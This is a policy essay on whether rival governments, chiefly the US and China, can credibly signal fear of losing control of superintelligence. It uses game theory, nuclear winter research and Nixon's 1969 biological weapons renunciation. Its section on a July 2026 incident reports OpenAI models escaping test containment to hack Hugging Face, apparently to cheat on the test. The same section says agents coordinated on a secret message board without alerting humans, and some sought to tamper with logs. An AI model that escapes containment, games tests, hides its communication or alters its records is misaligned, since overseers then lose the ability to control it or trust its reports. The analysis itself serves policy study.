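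### What particular acts would prove

| Act | Cost to a state that is afraid | Cost to a state that is pretending | What a rival could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing a training run | Lost progress, partly offset by a lower risk of ruin | Lost progress, unless it continues in secret | Power use at large sites, but not what the chips are doing |
| Admitting inspectors | Exposed secrets and more risk of sabotage | The same, plus the risk of getting caught | A great deal at the sites they visit, nothing at hidden ones |
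| Publishing damaging safety findings | Embarrassment and lost customers | The same, but it gains if the findings frighten its rival | The findings, but not what the state left out |
| Restricting its own companies | Slower growth and political opposition | The same, unless it exempts a secret project | The law, but not always its enforcement |
| Sharing safety methods | Little, since a safer rival also protects it | A rival that is less afraid to race | The method, but not whether the state kept a better one |

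A pause is stronger evidence of fear when the race is close. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state level with a careful rival gives up 32 percentage points of its chance of winning by not racing, while a state with a lead of 0.3 gives up fewer than 4. If Parrack is right that the United States could slow down without losing its advantage, an American slowdown would be weak evidence of fear. Amodei made a similar promise in September, writing that pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead" (Amodei). That may reassure Americans, but Beijing can infer from it that the United States would give up little by slowing down.

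A pause is also hard to verify from outside. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong. Even a visible pause might have a cause other than fear, such as a chip shortage in China.

Admitting inspectors is the most informative act in the table, because only a government that is lying has to worry about what they will find. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. But Beijing would have little reason to trust evaluators chosen by an American company, and would want its own experts or ones it had helped to select. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying what each side is doing. The two governments could do this without committing to admit inspectors.

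A company that reports that its model is dangerously capable is also advertising the model. Admitting that it cannot control the model does the company more harm, because customers may leave and regulators may step in. Amodei made such an admission in his September essay when he wrote that Anthropic had incidents similar to OpenAI's escape into Hugging Face's systems, though less severe. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* warns that costly signals in AI involve tensions between transparency, privacy and security, and can confuse some audiences.

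A state's restrictions on its own companies are easy to misread. China's rules for generative AI could reflect a fear of losing control, or equally the Communist Party's wish to control what people read. In the United States, safety rules could protect the largest companies, which can best afford to comply. Yoder finds this kind of ambiguity especially harmful to reassurance, because a state with hostile aims will offer whichever explanation worries its rival least. In the 1930s, for example, Nazi Germany said it wanted only to unite ethnic Germans.

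Sharing safety methods may be some evidence that a government's fear is real, although it seems to require too little sacrifice to prove it. A government that only pretends to be afraid wants its rival to stay frightened, and a method that worked would make the rival more willing to race. But the pretender could share an outdated or ineffective method, and its rival might be unable to tell.

Even a large and genuine sacrifice may not convince a suspicious rival. When the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet Union did not believe it.

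### Suspicion of the September warnings

Chinese commentators applied much the same test to Amodei's call for a slowdown. *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), from the state-backed newspaper Global Times, argued that a company that believed in slowing down would act on that belief. Instead, Anthropic was preparing to raise $100 billion on the stock market, and Amodei's essay appeared the day after those plans became public. Anthropic had also agreed to buy computing power worth $35 billion from Lambda, $45 billion from Nscale and more than $100 billion from Amazon.

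These contracts show that Anthropic expected to keep growing, but its leaders may still have been afraid. A company that wanted everyone to slow down but expected nobody to would also have signed them. Anthropic later decided to wait 14 days before using new models in research and to delay a training run by six weeks. Those decisions involved some sacrifice, but not much compared with the size of these contracts.

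Other Chinese reactions focused on who would benefit. The commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wanted "technological hegemony", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). A Global Times editorial called it a "Cold War playbook" whose real purpose was to hold back Chinese AI (The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, 2026). In *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's Daily Online, 2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Amodei wanted to protect his company from cheaper Chinese models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said a company becomes "strategic infrastructure", and therefore more valuable, when it sells a technology that could decide the future of civilisation.

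Some Americans made the same accusation. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the proposal regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, and wrote, "Stop pretending the motive for slowdown is purely altruistic." The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei's plan would end open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

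A commercial motive is a good reason to discount a warning, but the warning may still be true. The accusers have interests too, since Palihapitiya invests in technology companies and Chinese state media defend China's.

Stan points out that the commerce ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as though it were White House policy. CSET notes that AI companies' motives may differ from those of their home state. If Anthropic made a ruinous sacrifice to slow down, that would prove its managers were afraid, but it would prove nothing about Trump, who was calling such fears a hoax.

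### Warnings that come with export controls

Amodei wanted tighter export controls and other measures alongside the slowdown, and wrote that these "would slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to hold the country back.

Someone who fears both a loss of control and Chinese dominance can consistently make both requests. But someone who feared only Chinese dominance would want the same controls, so wanting them is not evidence of fearing a loss of control. The controls also remind Beijing that the person giving the warning gains if China heeds it.

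American arguments for the controls strengthen this suspicion. Feith (2026) defended them to a Senate committee as a way to preserve America's advantages in a race it must win. Anthropic also credits them with protecting the American lead. Even limits on American companies can look like containment, since Lifland and colleagues recommend them partly because they would slow China as well.

Lifting the chip controls would hurt Washington, but it would send the wrong signal. It would suggest that the United States did not want to dominate China, but a government afraid of losing control of AI would not want more chips going to projects whose AI might escape human control. Washington would be more convincing if it kept the controls and accepted an equally painful limit at home, under inspection.

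Export controls could make China's professions of fear easier to believe. Yoder suggests that a state can discourage a rival from faking good intentions by applying limited containment whatever the rival does, so that the rival gains nothing by pretending. This works only if the policy is steady. The United States has repeatedly loosened and tightened its controls, which gives China reason to hope that professing fear will get it more chips.

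### When a rival takes the fear seriously

A rival may believe that a government is afraid but misjudge what it is afraid of. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said that fast-improving Chinese models had made American companies nervous. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said. If China's leaders agreed with him, they would take each new warning as a sign that China was catching up and have more reason to speed up.

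A government's sincere fear of losing control can also alarm its rival. In the earlier illustration, a government that feared ruin as well as domination stood to lose 1.3 instead of 1 if its rival finished, so it had more reason to sabotage the project. If a government proved this fear, it would also reveal that it might attack. Its rival might then hide or harden its data centres, and might refuse inspections because they would show an attacker where to strike.

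To deter a rival, a government that professes fear has to convince the rival that it would attack an intelligence recursion but leave ordinary AI research alone. Yoder cites Thomas Schelling's point that "stop or I'll shoot" works only if the other side believes it will be safe once it stops. The more frightened the government sounds, the harder it is for the rival to believe that its ordinary research would be safe.

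### Pretending not to be afraid

A government can also hide its fear. Yoder explains that states trying to reassure a rival play down their differences, while states bargaining over something they both want exaggerate how hard they will fight for it. A government that hoped to get chips or trade concessions in return for its restraint would therefore have reason to sound unworried. Trump's claim that "whoever wins AI wins" may be a sincere belief or a bargaining position.

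Boasts are easier to make credible than reassurances. A leader who promises the public that the country will win the AI race and then slows down looks weak and may lose votes, a penalty political scientists call an audience cost. A leader who means the promise never faces that penalty, so the promise is risky only for someone who is bluffing. In experiments that Yoder reviews, the public punished leaders for backing down from a threat, but punished them less, or not at all, for breaking a reassurance to a rival. A president who only pretended to be unafraid could also be hurt politically by dropping the pretense.

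Racing is weak evidence that a government is unafraid. In the example with C = 10, a frightened government that expects its rival to race loses only 0.03 by racing too.

Chinese state media have professed and dismissed the fear at the same time. The Global Times editorial that attacked Amodei's essay also warned that excluding China would raise the "risks of loss of control" in AI worldwide. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), published the same day, reported Chinese experts' view that no winner of an AI race could escape its safety risks. These statements came with an argument for giving China more access to technology, so an American official could distrust them for the same reason Chinese officials distrusted Amodei's.

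## How rival governments could come to share knowledge of the danger

Two governments that both fear losing control of superintelligence can still race if either misjudges what the other believes. Secret messages between them may not be enough to prevent such mistakes.

A fact is mutual knowledge when everyone involved knows it. It is common knowledge when everyone also knows that the others know it, knows that the others know that, and so on. If American and Chinese scientists each secretly persuade their own leader that superintelligence would escape control, the danger is mutual knowledge. If they persuade both leaders in the same room, it can become common knowledge.

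### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that two players may fail to cooperate even after exchanging many confirmations. The problem is closely related to an older puzzle in which two generals can win only if they attack together, but their messengers may never arrive.

In a version about AI, two governments must each decide whether to halt their projects. The payoffs are invented:

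- racing is worth 0;
- if the danger is real and both halt, each gains 1;
- a government that halts alone, or halts when the danger is not real, loses 2.

A government should therefore halt only if it is more than 67 per cent sure that the danger is real and that its rival will halt too.

There is a 49 per cent chance that the danger is real, and only Washington finds out whether it is. If it is real, Washington's computer automatically sends Beijing a warning. Beijing's computer confirms receipt, Washington's confirms that confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost.

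| What a government knows | What may have happened | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Washington finds no danger | There is no danger | Race |
| Beijing receives no warning | No danger (99%), or a lost warning (1%) | Race |
| Washington sends a warning and gets no confirmation | A lost warning (50.3%), or a lost confirmation (49.7%) | Race |
| Beijing confirms the warning and hears nothing more | A lost confirmation (50.3%), or a lost reply to it (49.7%) | Race |

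In the third row, a lost warning is slightly more likely than a lost confirmation, because Beijing can send a confirmation only if the warning arrives. If the warning was lost, Beijing is in the second row and will race. Washington can therefore be at most 49.7 per cent sure that Beijing will halt, which is too low for Washington to halt. Beijing can work this out, so it races in the fourth row, and the same reasoning applies after ten messages or a thousand. Both governments may know that the danger is real and that the other knows it too, yet neither halts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* works through a similar example, with the same 51 per cent chance that the first message is never sent.

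Secret messages could still support restraint, depending on how risky it is to halt alone. The sender of the last message always thinks the chance that it arrived is just under one half, so a government that needs less confidence than that could halt. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, evenly matched states could hold back if they saw ruin as five times as bad as a safe win is good, but not if they saw it as only twice as bad. Common knowledge therefore matters most to governments that are only moderately afraid.

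The proof also assumes that each government reasons perfectly through every step and is certain that the other does too. Real officials would probably stop worrying after a few confirmations, but they might worry a great deal about the first few, particularly if a mistake could make them lose the race.

### Why public events are different

Messages work better if both sides get them from the same source. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players in the same way, and they can cooperate if messages fail rarely enough. Suppose a mediator in the example above sent the warning to both capitals, and each copy had a 99 per cent chance of arriving. A government that received its copy would be 99 per cent sure that its rival had too, well above the 67 per cent it needs.

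When two leaders hear a warning together at a public event, they don't have to worry about whether a last message arrived, because each can see that the other has heard the warning and has noticed them hearing it. A private meeting can also achieve this between the leaders, but they depend on ministers, generals and companies who were not there. *Faulty Communication* finds that cooperation can still fail when more than two players meet publicly in groups that never include everyone. A televised statement reaches the leaders and everyone they depend on at once.

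The UN Security Council held a public meeting on AI on 23 September 2026, the day before Trump and Xi met at the White House. Roytburg reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI told the Council, on which the United States and China both have permanent seats, that AI had become a threat to global security. Because the meeting was public, the warning became common knowledge, and each government could be sure that the other had heard it. But neither government had issued the warning, and the meeting did not show whether either believed it.

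### Joint assessments

A joint scientific assessment could give both governments the same account of the danger, written by people both had helped choose. The closest existing example is the International AI Safety Report, which about 100 experts write under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Around 30 countries, including the United States and China, nominated members of the panel that advised on the first full edition, published in January 2025. The United States declined to back the second edition in February 2026.

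The 2025 edition reported that its experts disagreed about loss of control. Some considered it implausible, others likely, and others thought it deserved attention mainly because it would be so severe. Reporting such disagreement honestly can make it common knowledge, but a government that wants to race can then cite the experts who see little danger.

China may also reject the terms of an assessment. On 30 August 2026 Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary channel of China's state broadcaster, accused the United States and Anthropic of presenting commercial competition as a safety issue. It called for "a scientific definition that both sides can accept", according to a translation in the newsletter ChinaTalk. The call supports writing an assessment jointly, though it may also be a way to delay accepting any existing one.

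### What nuclear winter research achieved

Cold War scientists gave both superpowers a warning much like the one about superintelligence. In late 1983 the American astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues published calculations suggesting that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cause severe cold across the northern continents. This "nuclear winter" could starve even a country that had destroyed its enemy without being hit itself. Two Soviet scientists, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov, reported similar results from their own climate model. Scientists in Washington and Moscow discussed the findings by satellite at a public conference. An international study involving some 300 scientists followed in 1985.

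American officials suspected Soviet propaganda. US intelligence analysts predicted in 1984 that Moscow would use the nuclear winter theory against American nuclear policy while leaving its own unchanged. They also expected Soviet officials to doubt the theory and demand very strong proof, because it threatened their military doctrine. The analyst Leon Gouré told Congress in 1985 that Soviet researchers had mostly repeated Western work. Aleksandrov's model was adapted from an American one, so its agreement with American results was weaker confirmation than it seemed. The science was also unsettled. In 1986 the American climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider calculated that the cooling would be much milder than earlier estimates.

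The evidence that research on nuclear winter changed policy is thin. Reagan mentioned nuclear winter in an interview in February 1985 as a reason to think nobody would win a nuclear war. The next month, the Pentagon told Congress that the possibility of nuclear winter strengthened the case for its existing policies, including missile defence. The Soviet stockpile kept growing until about 1986. Gorbachev said in 2000 that American and Russian models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. That is the best evidence that the research influenced a leader, but he said it long afterwards and had other reasons to cut the arsenal, such as Soviet economic problems.

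Even a joint warning with a clear physical mechanism left both governments free to draw the conclusion they already preferred. The risk of losing control of AI would be harder to establish, because nobody can calculate what goals a superintelligence would have the way climate scientists calculate how much sunlight smoke blocks.

### Shared tests and demonstrations

Experts from both countries could watch an AI system escape a test environment or fail to stop on command. A demonstration would be more vivid than a report, and both sides would see the same thing. But it would show only that this system had escaped or failed to stop, so a sceptical government could blame poor engineering and assume that its own developers would do better.

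The United States and China plan to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). The exchange could help them interpret each other's results, but it does not commit them to joint testing. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests they might start by exchanging technical information that reveals no sensitive details.

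The American government has also become less open about its own tests. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Trump administration officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government, to pause its public reports in 2026. In a letter to the Commerce Department that August, Khanna (2026) complained that the centre had no permanent director and refused to publish some of its findings on Chinese models. Withholding results prevents Beijing from learning from them and leaves Washington unsure what Beijing knows.

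Khanna's letter also quotes a researcher who found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, lacked the guardrails to stop it "cheating or escaping the sandbox". A joint test of that model alongside an American one could show each government that the problem is not limited to its rival's models.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

An unplanned escape by an AI system might be more convincing than a demonstration. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had disabled some of their safeguards and given them only limited internet access. The models reached the internet anyway and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, apparently to cheat on the test, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*.

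Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and had reported it to law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried it out, as described in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

*OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to support a joint investigation. Three outside researchers from AI safety groups, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, then spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the AI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board. None of them alerted a human, according to ChinaTalk, and at least a fifth showed interest in tampering with the records of their actions.

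OpenAI and the outside researchers published separate reports on 26 August and also issued both in Chinese, so American and Chinese experts could read the same findings and know that their counterparts could too. But according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI still had not disclosed everything about the incident. The outside researchers also worked for American nonprofits, so a suspicious Chinese official would want Chinese investigators to check the evidence.

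A joint investigation would be difficult to arrange. According to the technology site The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation requires complete records, interviews with staff, permission to run the models involved and ways to search their training data. A foreign intelligence service would want much the same access. The two governments might have to leave the most sensitive work to a few people they both trusted, and everyone else would have to take those people's word for what they found.

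Even simple facts became matters of national pride. Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, because the safeguards on leading American models blocked its requests for help. Hugging Face's head of machine learning said that GLM-5.2 helped contain the attack very quickly, and China's official news agency, Xinhua, said that the model had "saved the day". But the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who read both reports closely, found no evidence that open models had helped significantly with defence during the attack. ChinaTalk concludes that Hugging Face mostly used the model afterwards, to work out what had happened. A joint finding could have settled how much the model helped to contain the attack.

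### Whether either government changed its view

Neither government clearly changed what it said about losing control of AI. The White House said that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had received a briefing and was monitoring the situation. In August a group of senators mentioned the incident in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), but as a reason to worry that companies would switch to Chinese models. Trump rejected guardrails in September. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still calling for American laboratories to keep their lead, this time as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

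In China, a newspaper published by the science ministry covered the incident prominently and in neutral, technical language, but suggested no change in policy. State-led social media accounts spread the hashtag "OpenAI lost control of its model". Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) notes that Xi called for AI to remain under human control in his July address in Shanghai. He repeated the phrase in September, but this isn't evidence that the incident changed his mind, because he gave the July address before OpenAI identified its models as the attackers.

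The incident may have affected what the two governments discussed. In May, Bessent had described the planned guardrails as a way to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting powerful models (Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). By September he was proposing that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. His focus had shifted from criminals to accidents, and the timing suggests that the incident contributed. The incident did not cause the talks themselves, because the governments had agreed in May to hold them, and the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported plans for them on the day OpenAI made its announcement.

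### The incident channel

The channel that Trump and Xi agreed to create in September could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. For at least five days, no one publicly confirmed who had attacked Hugging Face. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, Beijing might have mistaken the attack for American sabotage, and a quick message from Washington could have explained what had happened.

By mid-November the U.S. and Chinese governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche argued that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. A government that had launched a real attack could also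 use the channel to claim it was an accident.

The channel also leaves out other countries. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian government health statistics service that were not open to the public, and nothing obliges Washington to tell Beijing about it. As a way of building common knowledge, a confidential channel has the same weakness as the electronic mail game. One government could use it to tell the other about an accident, but the companies, legislators and allies who influence a decision to halt might never hear of it. A joint summary published after each serious incident would reach them too.

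### A statement by both leaders

In November 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in Geneva that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reagan had already used almost the same words in a 1982 radio address, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had said in 1981 that only someone bent on suicide would start a nuclear war in the hope of winning it. With the joint statement, each government endorsed the idea in front of the other and the world.

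The statement did not commit either side to giving up any weapons. In 1986 the United States exceeded the limits of SALT II, an arms control treaty it had signed but never ratified. Soviet leaders still distrusted American missile defence. The two countries signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1987, but that followed long negotiations and included detailed inspections, so it is hard to tell how much the statement contributed. It may have made later agreements easier to defend at home.

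The leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France repeated in January 2022 that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The next month, Russia invaded Ukraine and Vladimir Putin put its nuclear forces on special alert. Governments can share the belief that nobody can win a nuclear war and still use the fear of one.

Trump and Xi have made no comparable joint statement about losing control of superintelligence. Only Washington announced that they had agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions, so even that agreement is not common knowledge. At the same meeting, Trump opposed global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

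Reagan and Gorbachev's joint statement on nuclear war expressed what both governments already believed. Trump has called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, so a joint statement on AI now would have to come before Washington shared the fear, and Beijing would have good reason to doubt it. But even a short statement that no country would win if AI escaped human control would give officials on both sides something to cite when they argued for restraint.

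### Whether warnings could speed up the race

Publicising the danger of superintelligence could backfire, because it also publicises its power. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration of deterrence, that a government values a safe win at 1 and ruin at −3. If an incident raises its estimate of the chance of ruin from 5 to 15 per cent, the value of a race that nobody stops falls from 0.80 to 0.40. But if the same incident also persuades the government that superintelligence would be at least 47 per cent more valuable than it had thought, racing looks at least as attractive as before.

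The reaction to the Hugging Face incident gives this worry some support. The agents had shown they could break into another company's systems without human direction, which is alarming but also useful to a military. In their letter, the senators treated safety measures as a competitive risk and noted that shares in a Chinese AI laboratory had roughly doubled after Washington suspended two Anthropic models in June. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators attributed Washington's interest in AI talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand. None of this shows that the incident made either government speed up, and both already had strong reasons to compete.

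Nuclear winter research avoided this problem because it gave governments another reason to fear using weapons they already owned, without offering them a new weapon. A warning about AI could come closer to having that effect if it focused on the builder's failure to stop its own system and the damage to the builder. But the July incident mainly damaged another company, so a government could see it as evidence of what AI might do to an enemy.

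## The US renunciation of biological weapons in 1969

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up America's biological weapons, saying that their consequences might be impossible to control. No treaty required this, and no rival had threatened to sabotage the programme. If fear of losing control was his real reason, the decision is a precedent for a great power voluntarily abandoning a dangerous technology. But declassified records show that he had several other reasons, some of which probably mattered more.

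### The policy review

The decision came from a review that began because officials worried about public criticism. In March 1968, about 6,000 sheep died in Utah after an aircraft tested a nerve gas spray at the Army's Dugway proving ground. In *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare*, his Senate testimony of April 1969, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson said the sheep had been grazing about 30 miles from the test area on average. Nerve gas is a chemical weapon, but critics usually attacked chemical and biological weapons together, and American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had already made the subject unpopular.

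Defense Secretary Melvin Laird expected the criticism to grow, so on 30 April 1969 he asked Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, for an immediate study, according to Wampler's *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (2001). Kissinger ordered one four weeks later.

In a secret summary that October, the National Security Council staff called biological weapons "relatively uncontrollable" because nobody could be confident of confining their effects even to a large target area. The staff concluded that lethal biological weapons had no clear military use because they were unreliable as well as uncontrollable, would probably add nothing in an all-out nuclear war, and would work too slowly for retaliation. The staff also considered the political consequences of keeping a full capability unacceptable.

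Laird's office recommended limiting the programme to defensive research, and every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported this. Ronald Spiers of the State Department advised Secretary William Rogers to back Laird. A panel of scientists advising the president had already recommended renouncing the weapons and destroying the stockpile.

*U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014) reproduces the minutes of the 18 November meeting at which Nixon heard the arguments. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wanted to keep the existing stocks and the option of making more. He said that the programme was cheap and that it would be a catastrophe if the United States could not respond to an attack. The factory at Pine Bluff in Arkansas could start production within 30 days, but would take two or three years to reopen if the government closed it. Wheeler later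 conceded that the Chiefs cared less about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and that they wanted at least a small defensive research programme.

Laird said biological weapons did not deter anyone. The president's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, pointed out that a disease might take two weeks to appear and that retaliation would take another two. He added that nobody knew how an agent would spread or whether it would cause an epidemic. The minutes contain no other discussion of epidemics. Nixon said little about the weapons' dangers but remarked that "the public relations aspect is very important".

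Nixon announced his decision a week later. In his written *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969), he warned that biological weapons have "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", including global epidemics and harm to future generations. The United States would renounce every method of biological warfare, dispose of its stocks and do only defensive research. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Nixon, 1969), he also endorsed the principles of a British draft treaty and said he hoped that other countries would do the same.

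### How much uncontrollability mattered

Nixon and his officials meant different things by losing control. To the officials, a weapon was uncontrollable if an attacker could not predict whom it would hit, which made it hard to use. Nixon described an epidemic that might reach everyone, including the country that started it. Nixon's fear is much closer to the one that matters for superintelligence, but it hardly appears in the records of the review.

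Nixon's stated reason also did not fit the American weapons well. Meselson told the senators that the military considered only diseases it believed could not pass from one person to another, because it did not want an epidemic to spread beyond the target. Anthrax and tularemia, two diseases the Army had turned into weapons, do not normally spread between people. Meselson warned that nobody could be completely sure how such an agent would behave, but the Army had already tried to avoid the danger Nixon cited.

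The best evidence that Nixon felt this fear is an anecdote about a novel. Interviewed at the age of 94 for Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, Meselson recalled giving Kissinger a copy of Michael Crichton's *The Andromeda Strain*, in which a deadly organism arrives from space. Kissinger passed it to Nixon and later told Meselson that it had made a big impression. But Meselson was recalling a second-hand account more than 50 years later, and the novel may have interested Nixon without determining his policy.

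Meselson made a different argument, based on cost. In 1963 he visited Fort Detrick, the Army's biological weapons laboratory in Maryland, where a colonel told him that anthrax would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson decided that a strategic weapon anyone could afford was against American interests, and that the United States was better off if such weapons stayed so expensive that only America, or at least only America and its friends, could have them. He pressed this point on officials for years and wrote papers for Kissinger, whom he knew from Harvard. He feared what other countries might do with a weapon they fully controlled. The staff summary noted that the weapons were cheap and that almost any industrial country could make them, but it did not list their spread among its reasons for giving them up.

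Nixon's next decision is a useful test of his motives. His announcement had left open what to do about toxins, poisons that living things produce. A toxin cannot reproduce, so it cannot start an epidemic. If Nixon had objected to biological weapons mainly because they could not be controlled, he could have kept toxins without contradicting himself.

The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep toxins. According to Meselson, Laird would have allowed those that chemists made artificially, and the State Department wanted to renounce them all. In *What Policy for Toxins?*, Meselson (1970) argued that the United States would lose nothing important by treating toxins as biological weapons. In February 1970 Nixon renounced toxins, however they were made. Kissinger later told Meselson that the only part of his paper that had mattered to the president was a section on presidential credibility. In it, Meselson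 quoted a newspaper editorial that asked how Nixon could renounce nerve gas and then accept botulism.

Comparing the three kinds of weapon helps to separate the possible reasons:

| | Germ weapons | Toxins | Lethal chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could they start an epidemic? | Possibly, though the Army avoided contagious diseases | No | No |
| Did officials see a military use for them? | Very little | Very little | Yes, to deter Soviet chemical attacks |
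| Did the public object to them? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What Nixon decided | Gave them up | Gave them up | Kept them, but promised not to use them first |

Military usefulness matches the decisions better than the risk of an epidemic does. The public objected to all three, so its opposition does not explain why Nixon kept one, but it may explain why he acted when he did and wanted so much publicity. According to Wampler, the day after the announcement Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that President Johnson could never have achieved it.

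Giving up biological weapons may have been a way to protect chemical ones. Laird complained at the November meeting that people who opposed biological warfare also attacked chemical weapons, which he considered necessary for deterrence. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which carried out Nixon's decision, began by banning the term "chemical and biological warfare" inside the government. Mauroni concludes that Nixon intended to keep and modernise chemical weapons while getting rid of biological ones.

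The weapons' uncontrollability therefore contributed to Nixon's decision, because it made them less useful and gave him a reason the public could easily understand. But nothing in these records suggests that it would have persuaded him to give up a weapon his generals thought they needed.

### Whether the weapons worked

Tests suggest that the weapons worked, despite officials' doubts about their military use. In Project Whitecoat, the Army infected hundreds of volunteers with tularemia and then cured them with antibiotics. The volunteers were Seventh-day Adventists, who refused to fight but were willing to help the Army in other ways. Meselson says that the tests showed very accurately how large a dose would cause an infection, and so how many aircraft an attack would need. In trials over the Pacific during the 1960s, aircraft sprayed live bacteria upwind of boats carrying caged monkeys,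 and many of the monkeys became infected.

*Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, says Nixon ended the programme just as it was succeeding after 25 years of work. National Security Council staff wrote that a small amount of agent could infect hundreds of square miles.

Meselson told the senators that weather and differences in people's resistance made the results of a biological attack extremely hard to predict, and that nobody could say whether an anthrax bomb would work. Tests that infected monkeys at sea do not prove that an attack on a city would go as planned. Meselson's main objection, which would have applied even to a weapon that worked perfectly, was that a biological attack could kill a large part of the Soviet population without damaging a single missile, and the survivors could still destroy the United States. He called such weapons "ridiculous"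 for a war between nuclear powers, though he thought they could be useful to poor countries that had no nuclear weapons.

The United States therefore gave up weapons that could probably have killed enormous numbers of people but added little to what its nuclear weapons could already do. The armed services had reached a similar conclusion. Meselson recalls that Fort Detrick had great difficulty persuading any of them to buy what it developed.

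### The Soviet response

The Soviet Union had publicly supported a ban before Nixon acted. The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, an index of declassified documents, lists a 1969 conversation in which Rogers and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, discussed a Soviet proposal at the United Nations to ban chemical and biological weapons. The two governments later agreed on a treaty that covered only biological weapons and toxins. They dropped the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for checking compliance on site. Both signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

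At the end of 1971, months before the signing, the Soviet leadership under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion of its secret biological weapons programme. Nearly 50 institutes and factories worked on it under civilian cover, along with five military sites, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest and most sophisticated biological weapons programme any country has undertaken.

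The Soviet Union also turned smallpox into a weapon, although it spreads easily from person to person and could have come back to Soviet cities. The programme continued after anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that the foreign and defence ministers helped to conceal the programme while Mikhail Gorbachev was trying to slow the nuclear arms race, and that Gorbachev received a memo about biological weapons in May 1990.

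Soviet leaders may have thought that the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek had been a deputy head of Biopreparat, the supposedly civilian organisation at the centre of the programme. After defecting in 1992, he wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and thought the United States had hidden its work better. Alibek joined only in 1975, so his account is good evidence of what the staff believed, but not of what Brezhnev believed in 1971. The programme's managers also had an obvious reason to tell their scientists that America was doing the same thing.

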